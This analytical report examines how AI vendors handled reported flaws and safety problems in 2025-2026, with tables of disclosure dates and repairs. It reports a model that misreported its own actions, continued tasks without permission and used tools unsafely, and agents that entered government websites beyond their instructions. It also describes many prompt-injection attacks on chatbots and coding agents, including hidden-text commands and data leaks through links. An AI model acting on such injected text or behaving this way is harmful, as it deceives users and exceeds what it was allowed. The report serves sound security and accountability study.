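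A year later OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Under OpenAI's internal rating system, a model with such capabilities might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. It also listed as safeguards better isolation, monitoring of everything the model did, and an evaluation that could block its use inside the company.

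Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations, with wider access to follow within days. It kept the most powerful cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed the release despite competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just insisted its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

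On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. She said it was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called the cancellation "a rare case of a major AI developer ditching a new release" for such reasons.

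The model failed alignment tests, which measure whether it does what people want. Nobody had reported a weakness that an attacker could use, although some coverage, including *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), described the problems as security concerns. The two kinds of problem overlap somewhat, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task may open files or websites it has no right to open. Still, the cancellation is mainly evidence of how OpenAI treats a model that fails alignment tests, and only indirect evidence of how it treats a reported security flaw.

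OpenAI did give up something of value by shelving the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had described it as its best at software engineering and professional work. But OpenAI may have lost little, because customers had received GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier and the company expected its next models to be more capable still. Launching a model that was worse at respecting limits would have been dangerous, and it could also have hurt OpenAI's business. The company had recently disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation, and Brockman was due at a White House meeting on AI the next day.

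Anthropic gives a similar reason for not shipping Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying that a failure could have done too much damage. Both companies worried about what a powerful model might do. Microsoft, by contrast, delayed Recall over a weakness in the product around the model, the same kind of problem that Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Cowork had at launch. OpenAI's decision to cancel a model therefore doesn't show that it would also hold back a product because of a data leak. Companies may well take more care over dangers that could make headlines around the world than over the theft of one customer's files.

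### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Counting good and bad decisions to calculate how often AI companies put the schedule first would give a result that depends almost entirely on which decisions became public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans 50 launches in a year. It ships 38 products with no known serious flaw, postpones ten to fix serious flaws, and ships two that it should have held back. If researchers expose both bad launches and the company announces one of the ten delays, outsiders see three decisions and conclude that 67% were bad. The true figure is 4% of all launches, or 17% of the 12 in which the company knew of a serious flaw.

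The error could go the other way. Researchers test famous products from large companies and may never look at a small vendor's assistant that went on sale with worse flaws. Companies also choose which delays to announce. Announcing a safety delay can reassure regulators and investors, so companies have reason to publicise these delays and to describe ordinary engineering delays as safety decisions. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the August slowdown may have been the first public example of its kind, and nobody outside the companies knows how many private ones came before it.

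A fair count would need more than a complete list of launches, because every large program ships with some known flaws and most of them are harmless. It would need a list of the flaws open on each release date, the harm the company expected from them, and the names of the people who saw that list before approving the launch. Those records would also show whether Google's security team was caught off guard and whether anyone on the Cowork team had read the October report.

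## How companies answered reports about consumer chatbots

Outsiders rarely learn who approved a launch, but a researcher who reports a flaw knows the date of the report and usually what the company replied. These seven cases from 2025 and 2026 concern OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude:

| Product | Kind of flaw | Date reported | Company's answer | Days to repair | Reward |
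|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, shared links | Coding error | 18 October 2026 | Confirmed in three days, then fixed | 8 | $5,000 |
| ChatGPT, Lockdown Mode | Coding error | Not published | Fixed on 18 September 2026 | Unknown, at most about 110 | Not published |
| ChatGPT, separation of accounts | Shared internal service, combined with prompt injection | Not published | Retired the service by 9 September 2026 | Unknown | Not published |
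| ChatGPT, agent | Prompt injection | 18 June 2025 | Fixed by early August 2025 | About 45 to 50 | Not published |
| Claude, file creation | Prompt injection | 25 October 2025 | Closed within an hour, accepted five days later | About 110 to 215 | Not published |
| Gemini, voice assistant | Prompt injection | August 2025 | Mitigated in mid-November 2025 | About 75 to 105 | Not published |
| Gemini, hidden text | Prompt injection | 18 September 2025 | Refused | No repair announced | None reported |

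### OpenAI's repairs in 2026

*A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its rating of the shared-link flaw from P2 to P1 after reproducing the theft of a private chat. Goyal writes that the first working version of the attack was not very realistic, because the victim would have had to connect an app that the researchers controlled. In the final version, the victim only had to open a link. The same coding error could look minor or critical depending on how much work the researchers put into demonstrating it, so even a company that ranks flaws honestly will rank some too low if researchers stop before showing how serious they are.

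The repair seems to have been thorough. OpenAI changed both versions of its web interface to reject the messages that the attack relied on. Blocking only the last step would have left an attacker a way into the main page. Parameter tested the flaw on its own accounts and reported no real attacks.

OpenAI drew more criticism for the reward than for the repair. In *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, Willison (2026) called $5,000 "a bit cheap" for such a serious flaw. OpenAI has since raised its rewards. A company that pays researchers little may still fix flaws quickly. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had fixed serious coding errors in ChatGPT but paid nothing to the researchers who found them. One of the researchers got around the first fix and then helped OpenAI complete it.

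Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting for people with especially sensitive data, limits the connections through which a prompt injection could send that data out. The security company Check Point found that pop-up windows could escape these limits. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) gives the repair date as 18 September, 48 days before the finding became public. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode in June, so it could have known about a way around it for at most about three and a half months before the repair.

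Exactly a month after that repair, Parameter reported the shared-link flaw, which involved the same feature for previewing web pages inside a chat. Check Point told The Hacker News that the two flaws were different, so OpenAI had apparently fixed one without finding the other. Missing the second flaw was not neglect, because nobody had told OpenAI about it by then and it also depended on a separate component for drawing graphs.

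Check Point also found the flaw in ChatGPT's separation of accounts, which Divya (2026) describes in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*. Code running for one user could leave data in an internal software store where another user's code could read it. An attacker could combine this flaw with prompt injection to obtain mail from a victim's connected Gmail account. The victim saw an ordinary answer and, at most, a label indicating that ChatGPT had accessed Gmail, which appeared too late to prevent the theft. OpenAI retired the store, which immediately closed the channel for every user, though prompt injection still has no complete remedy.

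The press reported the weakness in September 2026, but nobody has published when Check Point told OpenAI about it. The date matters because of an incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports Check Point's claim that it demonstrated the weakness before the activity that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. If Check Point reported the weakness immediately and OpenAI left the service running, the delay may have contributed to the compromise. If Check Point reported it later, OpenAI may have retired the service because of the incident.

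### Google's refusal to filter hidden text

The Unicode standard for text includes "tag" characters that most programs do not show but a language model can still read. Viktor Markopoulos of FireTail, a company that sells AI security tools, found that an attacker could use them to hide false details in a calendar invitation. The user sees an ordinary meeting, but Gemini describes one with a different organiser or link.

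Google told FireTail that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reasons, which were that the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Social engineering means tricking a person rather than breaking into a system. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* took this to mean that Google held the user responsible.

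Google's position is more reasonable than that summary suggests, because an attacker who cannot use invisible characters may be able to hide instructions in other ways. In July 2025, two months before FireTail's report, Tom's Hardware described an attack that used white text on a white background to make Gemini add a false security alert to its summary of an email. Google had already published mitigations for similar attacks. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) mentions that the company had also described a layered defence against prompt injection in general. Analysts might sensibly prefer improving that defence to blocking each method of hiding text separately.

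Markopoulos's own account, vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, answers the first part of Google's argument well by pointing out that Gemini reads the invitation even if the victim has not accepted it. In ordinary social engineering, a careful person has some chance of noticing that a message is odd. Here the calendar entry looks normal, and the false information comes from an assistant that the user has reason to trust. Google was right that the attack involves deceiving a person, since the victim still has to act on the false information, but the attack does not depend on the user being careless.

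The researchers also warned of a worse attack. Tom's Guide's *Researcher finds security flaw in Gemini* quotes them as saying that a hidden command in an email could tell an assistant to search the inbox and send out contact details. This would work without deceiving the victim. But the Gemini demonstrations in Markopoulos's account involve false details and links, not stolen mail. Google's word "only" fits those demonstrations, but it is a risky prediction about an assistant with access to people's email.

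It is harder for Google to explain why ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot resisted the attack while Gemini, like Grok and DeepSeek, did not. The makers of the three resistant products apparently removed the hidden characters before the model read them. Such a filter is ordinary code and does not require a general solution to prompt injection, though it would have to leave the characters in place for a few legitimate uses, such as the flag emojis of England and Scotland. If the filter cost $100,000 to write and test (an invented figure), preventing 100 frauds of $1,000 each would justify the expense.

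Filtering would probably have made at least this attack harder. Google could reply that the filter would not prevent even those 100 frauds, because the attackers would use white text instead. This is plausible for email, but attackers cannot hide white text in a calendar title, which has no colour settings. Whether the refusal was neglect depends on how often criminals would use this attack, and there are no published figures on this.

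Commercial pressure does not explain the refusal very well. The filter would hardly have delayed a launch or made Gemini less convenient, and competitors under similar pressure seem to have installed one. More likely, Google's analysts classified the report as a type of problem that the company does not treat as a security flaw, and then had no reason to ask how easy it would be to fix.

There is little sign of change since then. Rehberger published a tool for hiding text this way, Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, in 2024, and in November 2025 he found that Google's Antigravity still followed invisible instructions. In January, FireTail (2026) tested a related trick that hides text in emojis. It worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's chatbot. Because this test was different, it doesn't show whether Google has started to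 remove the characters used in the original trick, and Google does not appear to have announced that it has.

### Type, severity or publicity

The type of flaw predicts some of the differences in the table. OpenAI fixed the only coding error with complete dates in eight days, while the three dated repairs of prompt injection took between about six weeks and seven months. We would expect this if engineers know how to correct code but have to experiment to change a model's behaviour. But one coding error is a tiny sample, and the error in OpenAI's Codex took about seven weeks to fix. Hidden text also does not fit the pattern, because it is the prompt injection that ordinary code can block most simply, yet it is the one Google refused to repair.

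Severity explains Google's decisions better. In August 2025, within about seven weeks of FireTail's report, the security company SafeBreach told Google about another prompt injection in Gemini. According to IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), an attacker could use phone notifications to make Gemini mistake the user's "yes" for permission to do something else, such as controlling home devices or changing a contact's number. Google mitigated this by mid-November with better classifiers, programs that try to recognise malicious content.

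Both attacks used text from a stranger to manipulate Gemini. Google acted on the attack that made Gemini do something without permission, but refused to act on the one that made it give false information. This matches Google's published rules, which count an injection that secretly changes a victim's account as a flaw. It also fits the low-stakes explanation, if false information is less dangerous than unauthorized actions.

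SafeBreach (2026) disputes this. It argues that attacks which manipulate only what an AI system tells people can have a much greater impact than they seem, and that vendors should consider what other people and systems do with the output. For example, a false meeting link could lead an employee to a fake login page, where their password would be stolen outside Gemini. Google may therefore rank flaws by harm but leave out much of the harm that deception causes. SafeBreach's work also illustrates why fixes for prompt injection do not last. Google had already stopped injected text from immediately activating an unrelated agent, but SafeBreach got around this by delaying the action.

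The slow repair of the Claude flaw is the clearest exception to ranking flaws by severity. The delay began when the report was put in the wrong category. This is an easy mistake, since the attack starts with a model following bad instructions but succeeds because of how engineers set up the network.

A user on the programmers' forum Hacker News offered one explanation for such mistakes, in reply to bflesch, a researcher who was unhappy with the response to a ChatGPT flaw they had reported. The user said that security teams stop engaging when their inboxes fill with reports that product teams will not accept. They then leave the first sorting to bounty programmes, which handle the "grayer" categories badly. bflesch answered that the report had included a working demonstration. This exchange is anecdotal, but it fits the pattern of reports about clear coding errors moving quickly while reports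 about model behaviour stall at the first sorting.

Companies addressed several of the flaws before they became public, so publicity cannot have triggered those repairs. OpenAI fixed the shared-link flaw two days before Parameter published it, and Google mitigated the voice assistant flaw more than six months before SafeBreach published its findings. The prospect of publicity may still have hurried the companies. Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before publishing it, also makes it likely that repairs will come before publication, whatever the company's motives.

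Cases in which publication came before any repair are more informative. International coverage did not lead Google to filter hidden text, as far as is publicly known, and Anthropic launched Cowork with the Claude flaw more than two months after the flaw became public. By contrast, when private ChatGPT conversations appeared in Google's search results in August 2025, OpenAI removed the option to make shared chats "discoverable", as Willison noted. The problem was a confusing design rather than a reported security flaw, but ordinary users could see the harm, and OpenAI lost very little by removing the option.

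### How published cases mislead

FireTail published its findings after Google refused to act, according to Cyber Security News. If Google had quietly installed a filter within a week, FireTail would have had a less interesting story and might not have published it. News coverage then makes refusals even more visible than repairs. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor that draws on news reports, records the refusal. A researcher who counts incidents in such a database will find the refusal but not the repairs that no newspaper covered.

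If researchers are five times as likely to write about a refusal as about a repair, a public record with equal numbers of each would mean that companies made five repairs for every refusal. Nobody knows how much more likely researchers are to write about refusals, and it probably depends on the flaw. Researchers write up a dramatic flaw, such as one that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account, even after a quick repair, but they write up a dull one only if the company handles it badly.

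Bounty terms keep other cases out of the public record. In 2025 a developer writing as requilence reported that ChatGPT had shown answers meant for other users. The developer emailed the report to OpenAI instead of using its bounty programme because the programme's terms barred participants from disclosing what they found. Researchers who want the money have to accept those terms, but anyone who expects to criticise the company has a reason to avoid them, so the most critical accounts are the most likely to be published.

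The most recent cases have the opposite bias. By early December 2026, a flaw reported in mid-October could be public only if the company had repaired it quickly or the researcher had decided not to wait. One that takes the customary 90 days will remain private until January. The eight-day repair of the shared-link flaw therefore does not show that OpenAI now fixes most flaws in about a week. Cases from 2025 better represent slow repairs because researchers have had time to publish them.

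Most of those who reported the flaws also sell security products. FireTail built a detector for hidden text after Google's refusal, and its January test was part of a post promoting its product. Check Point followed its report on Lockdown Mode with advice that organisations should "look beyond model security" and see more of how they use AI, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The advice may be sound, but it also helps sell the kind of product Check Point makes. Such companies have reason to choose alarming examples and to describe possible attacks more serious than those they have demonstrated. They are less free to invent an AI company's reply or the date of a repair, because that company could easily contradict them.

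## How companies answered reports about business and cloud AI products

Vendors have reason to repair flaws faster in products that can reach a company's mail, code or passwords than in consumer chatbots, because the flaws can do more harm and one business customer may be worth thousands of individual subscribers. The published cases give little evidence that they do. Microsoft took about five months to repair the best-known flaw in its business assistant, and Cursor took about seven months or more to correct an ordinary coding error.

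### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's mail, documents and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot leak internal data, even if the employee clicked on nothing. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Microsoft released a first fix for the flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the full repair took five months. Aim waited until then to publish its findings. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

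Microsoft gave EchoLeak the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a severity score of 9.3. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026), which still counts as high.

Five months is a long time to leave such a flaw open, but Microsoft was evidently working on it for at least part of that time. The lack of a complete remedy for prompt injection may explain why the first fix failed, but it is a weaker explanation for why that fix took three months. Microsoft might have limited the danger sooner by excluding external email from Copilot's searches, though customers would have lost a useful part of the product.

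Microsoft also knew about this kind of attack before Aim's report. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in the same product in February 2024. An email could make Copilot collect sensitive messages and hide their contents in a link, but the attack worked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July, again after about five months. Six months later, Aim showed that this kind of attack could work without a click.

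In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in which one click on a genuine Microsoft link could expose a user's mail and files. Microsoft rated it critical, as The Next Web reported, although its published rules normally reserve that rating for injections that need no action by the victim. Microsoft gave it a numerical score of 6.5, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than the database did, which suggests that it does not always play down its flaws. Varonis found another flaw that worked through a link, in both the consumer and business versions of Copilot, and Microsoft patched it in August, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt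 Injection* (2026).

### Two reports that Microsoft and Google declined

Microsoft, by contrast, closed a report about Copilot Chat without a fix. The security company Checkmarx found that malicious text on a website could make the assistant leak a secret key from a programmer's computer through an image request. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* says the company reported the flaw on 15 October 2025. Microsoft said on 28 October that its engineers were still working on the issue, then closed the report on 4 November.

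Microsoft said the behaviour was not a vulnerability because the attack needed several actions that users would not take by default, did not work reliably, and triggered warnings. It also assumed that users review and trust the code they choose to run. These are good reasons to rank the flaw below EchoLeak, and Checkmarx admits that getting the assistant to read the malicious page can be difficult. They justify calling the flaw minor, but not denying that it was a vulnerability. A precaution was also already known, since Google's Gemini blocked images from outside addresses to prevent this kind of attack.

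Gemini still displayed links, however, and Checkmarx told Google that an attacker could hide private data in a link and wait for the user to click it. Google closed the report after four days with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its written reply, Google gave another reason, that the problem was not severe enough for the security team to track. As Checkmarx argued, Google ought to warn users if a fix is infeasible, but a warning would be unnecessary if the risk is trivial.

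A fix was feasible, since *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon had dealt with a similar leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. Google might reasonably think that Gemini's users would lose more from this than they would gain, since almost every link in an answer is harmless. If so, its decision not to do the same was triage, but we would also expect a company under commercial pressure to avoid a fix that made its product less convenient.

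### Three coding agents and no advisory

The three coding agents from which Aonan Guan extracted secret keys read requests and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, so a stranger could attack them by posting there. The dates come from BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*:

| Agent | Reported | Reward | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 17 October 2025 | $100, on 25 November 2025 | Blocked one command and added advice to its documentation |
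| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 29 October 2025 | $1,337, on 20 January 2026 | Added instructions telling the model to be careful |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 8 February 2026 | $500, on 4 March 2026 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports Google's reward, which The Next Web had called undisclosed. BestHub also says GitHub deployed a fix in March. This seems to conflict with GitHub's reply to Guan, in which the company called the flaw an "architectural limitation" that it was still looking for ways to restrict.

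Anthropic understood how serious the flaw in its tool was. The Next Web reports that Anthropic asked Guan whether the technique could also steal keys to the customer's GitHub account. Guan confirmed that it could, and Anthropic raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4. But Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's account. This is an odd position, because the tool's job is to look for security flaws in code that other people have submitted.

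The companies could have done more than make these partial repairs, even though prompt injection has no complete remedy. Guan mainly recommended giving each agent only the tools and keys its job requires, so that a hijacked agent could do little damage. An agent that reviews code rarely needs unrestricted permission to run commands. Anthropic left that permission mostly in place and blocked the one command in Guan's demonstration. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack would still work in principle, though he had not tried to defeat the repair completely.

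The companies do have a defence. GitHub does not normally give secret keys to an agent that is handling code from outsiders, so many customers were never exposed. It had also built three extra layers of protection into its agent, which is more than an indifferent company would have done. Guan got around all three, and when GitHub dismissed the report as a known issue, he pointed to one of them as proof that the company had meant to prevent the theft.

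The lack of any advisory or CVE matters because many companies stay on one version of a tool like Anthropic's so that updates cannot break their systems. A company that settled on a version in September 2025 would still be running it after Anthropic changed the tool in November, and its scanning software would not flag the flaw. An attacker who watches for changes in Anthropic's public code could learn about the flaw before the company did.

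A vendor might keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to a weakness it had only partly repaired. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay, but it stopped applying when Guan published his findings in April 2026. The Next Web's explanation is that no established framework exists for disclosing prompt injection flaws, but vendors had already disclosed some. Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak, although it had fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers didn't need to act. By August 2025, flaws in Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that let an attacker steal data or run code also had CVE numbers.

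Those two numbers appear in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up*, the index to Rehberger's series on AI coding tools. Rehberger published 29 posts that August, which he called the Month of AI Bugs. Four were about Windsurf, and Amazon Q Developer, Google's Jules, Devin AI and Amp Code had three each. Only two titles mention a fix, both for Amp Code. The index does not record how vendors responded to the other flaws, so it does not show what share were fixed. Rehberger found that invisible text could control Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf and Amp Code. Amp Code's maker had fixed this by August 2025, a month before FireTail reported the same kind of weakness in Gemini and Google refused to act.

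### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. Anthropic created it in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and most makers of coding tools have adopted it. An application can make a connection by starting a program on the same computer. The application supplies the command, and Anthropic's software libraries run it without checking whether it is safe.

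OX Security told Anthropic about this in January 2026 and published its findings in April. It argued that an attacker who can influence the command, for example through a badly designed settings page, can take over the computer. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a design flaw in Anthropic's libraries that every developer who uses them inherits. OX says that it ran commands on six working commercial platforms and that up to 200,000 servers may be vulnerable.

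Anthropic declined to change the design. The *Ox Security Report* by flyingpenguin quotes a reply that OX attributes to Anthropic: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this position comes from OX's account, and that the only word Anthropic had explicitly put on record was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic thinks developers are responsible for checking what reaches the command.

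This position deserves serious consideration, because a program that starts other programs has to run commands. The danger arises when a developer lets a stranger choose the command, and only the developer knows which parts of an application strangers can reach. Several other organisations agreed. FastMCP, a project that builds on the protocol, told OX that starting a program this way is "by design", and LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, said that application authors must check untrusted input.

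OX's best reply is that many developers will get this wrong, while a few changes to the libraries would protect them all. Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, filtered the commands as Anthropic expects developers to do, but OX still got around the filter. To use invented figures, if 10,000 projects each needed $1,000 of work to check their commands properly, the total would be $10 million, and some of them would still make mistakes. If a safer default in the libraries cost $1 million, it would be the better choice even if it prevented only some of the attacks.

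A strict default could also break working applications, but one of OX's four proposals avoids most of this disruption. Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode only if their application builds commands from changing input. Anthropic instead changed its security guidance, advising developers to use these connections with caution. OX's proposal looks like an easy precaution that a vendor would adopt if it bore most of the harm, though only someone who maintains the libraries could say how many applications it would disrupt.

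The "150M+ downloads" OX mentions include repeated downloads by the same developers, and most of them probably lead to applications where no stranger can influence the command. Of the ten entries in OX's table of affected products, three were patched, one had only a warning, and six were listed as reported. OX sells protection against the problem, and the flyingpenguin post, which is very hostile to Anthropic, promotes its author's security tool.

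Anthropic also no longer controlled MCP alone. According to Tom's Hardware, it had given the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, a month before OX's report. The protocol's July 2026 revision showed that large changes were possible. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that the revision strengthened the rules for proving identity and removed some older risks, but left more for developers to do. Kale, who builds systems with MCP, similarly writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that the revision shifts security enforcement to companies' own systems and developers.

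### Cursor's seven-month wait

On 15 December 2025 Mindgard told Cursor that, on Windows, its code editor would run a malicious program with a particular name as soon as someone opened a project containing it. The flaw did not involve the AI model.

The Hacker News (2026) gives the fullest account of how Cursor handled Mindgard's report. An automated system failed to invite Mindgard to Cursor's private bounty programme, and Cursor's head of security took a month to reply. Mindgard then resubmitted the report. HackerOne, the platform that runs the programme, closed it the next day as out of scope, then reopened it, reproduced the flaw and confirmed on 20 January that Cursor had the details. Mindgard asked for updates in February, March and April, received no answer, and published the flaw on 14 July 2026.

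Cursor replied the next day in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*. It said that the flaw was outside its bounty programme because customers decide which projects to open, which it called "shared responsibility". It also stressed that the attack worked only on Windows and only if the malicious program was already in the folder. Customers who handle untrusted projects could turn on Workspace Trust, a setting that opens such projects in a restricted mode, and a business could enforce it on every computer. Cursor admitted that it should have answered Mindgard sooner.

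Cursor's response is partly fair, because many programmers open only their colleagues' projects, and a business can enforce one setting more reliably than it can train every employee. But programmers routinely download strangers' code, and by publishing a project, an attacker can easily create the precondition that Cursor called narrow. The Hacker News pointed out that Workspace Trust would help only if Cursor applied it before looking for the program, which Mindgard had not tested.

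The fix was simple and well known. Cursor had to look for the real program in its proper location instead of in the project folder. Git Credential Manager Core, a tool that stores programmers' passwords, needed a fix for the same kind of error in 2020. Cursor eventually fixed its error, and in August it told users to update to version 3.13.25 or later.

The date of the repair is disputed. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability*, reports that Cursor patched the flaw shortly before Mindgard's publication. A customer on Cursor's forum mentioned press coverage in which the company said it had addressed the flaw on 13 July. But Cursor's statement of 15 July did not name a repaired version, and the company announced the change only in August. The flaw stayed open for 210 days if the July date is right, and for up to about eight and a half months if it is not.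 Either way, Cursor acted around the time of publication.

Cursor's delay is one of the clearest cases of neglect in the public record. The company knew of the flaw, the fix was cheap, and it released more than 70 versions while Mindgard waited, according to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*. The CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026), gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and appears to come from the security company VulnCheck, not Cursor. The delay might still have been reasonable if attacks were extremely unlikely, but the fix probably cost so little that preventing even a few thefts would have paid for it.

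Commercial pressure is harder to establish, because Cursor put out so many releases that it could have added the repair without postponing any of them. Poor organisation explains the failed invitation and the long silence, especially since Cursor fixed a different flaw and published an advisory for it in February, while Mindgard was waiting. It does not explain Cursor's response to another security company, Cymulate, which reported the same weakness in Cursor's command-line tool. Cursor rejected that report after eight days, having considered this kind of flaw and decided that it was the customer's responsibility.

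Cursor worked much faster after the bad publicity. On 20 July Manifold Security told Cursor that its command-line agent could run an attacker's commands before asking whether the user trusted a project. Mascellino reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (2026) that Cursor took three days to make the agent ask before running the commands. It then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory. In 2025 Cursor had treated a very similar flaw as a vulnerability with a severity of 8.8. Five months after fixing that flaw, it had built the new feature with the same weakness.

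The silence created extra work for customers. The customer on Cursor's forum complained that it was "entirely on us to piece together from press articles" whether the first flaw had been fixed. A Cursor employee confirmed the fix in *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, called the criticism fair and promised to improve how the company communicates such issues.

### The same flaw at several companies

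When researchers report the same weakness to several vendors, the type of flaw cannot explain differences in their responses. In early 2026 the security company Wiz told six vendors that their coding agents could ask a user to approve a harmless-looking edit and then change a different, sensitive file. Wiz's *GhostApproval* reports that Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem promptly, Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report and then stopped responding, and Anthropic rejected it.

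Anthropic argued that users who trust a folder and approve an edit are responsible for that decision, and that the attack was therefore "outside our threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*. This is unconvincing because the user had approved a different edit from the one the agent made. Anthropic may have come to agree, since Forkast reports that the company later patched Claude Code and that the flaw has a CVE number.

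All six companies compete in the same market, so competition alone cannot explain why only three fixed the flaw. Size cannot explain it either, since Cursor is much smaller than Amazon or Google. Cursor's prompt repair also makes its treatment of Mindgard look less like a general unwillingness to spend money on security. Analysts apparently blamed Cursor for a misleading approval and the customer for a malicious project.

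Cymulate's reports about malicious programs in project folders were less successful. GitHub paid a reward but lowered the severity rating, Google accepted the finding without releasing a patch, and OpenAI and Cursor rejected the reports they received. OpenAI reasoned that an attacker who could replace the genuine program would already control the computer, but The Hacker News noted that Cymulate had described a different attack. None of the four had fixed the flaw by 4 June 2026, although it was an ordinary coding error with a known remedy.

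A third comparison shows that repaired flaws can return. Manifold found eight flaws that made seven coding agents run commands from a project's settings, and four were still unpatched on 1 September, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI published three CVEs for the same kind of flaw in its Codex products that day. In November 2025, Anthropic had stopped Claude Code from running the risky check before the user agreed to trust a folder. Manifold found the old behaviour again in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic corrected it within three version numbers. Engineers who release new versions every few days can easily undo an earlier repair unless they test for it each time. The attack works only if the victim receives the project as a complete set of files, because an ordinary download from GitHub omits the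 dangerous settings.

### Whether higher stakes brought quicker repairs

These are the business cases in which both the report and the company's response have at least approximate dates:

| Product | Kind of flaw | Reported | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden data in links | Prompt injection | February 2024 | About five months |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, EchoLeak | Prompt injection | January 2025 | About five months |
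| Gemini, data in links | Prompt injection | 5 October 2025 | Refused after 4 days |
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | Prompt injection | 15 October 2025 | Refused after 20 days |
| Claude Code Security Review | Prompt injection | 17 October 2025 | 39 days, partial |
| Cursor, malicious program | Coding error | 15 December 2025 | About 7 to 8.5 months |
| Cursor, commands before trust | Coding error | 20 July 2026 | 3 days, partial |

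Where the dates are known, companies took between about six weeks and seven months to fix prompt injection flaws in consumer chatbots. Fixes to business products took about as long, and the fastest was incomplete. One reason may be that engineers have more to test, since a change to Microsoft 365 Copilot must not disrupt the work of thousands of companies. The published cases are also too few and too dependent on researchers' choices to reveal a moderate difference in speed. But if access to company data regularly made vendors hurry, we would expect these cases to include at least one quick and complete fix for a serious prompt injection flaw, and they don't.

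They also come from assistants and coding tools, so the result may not apply to Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, which businesses use to build their own AI applications.

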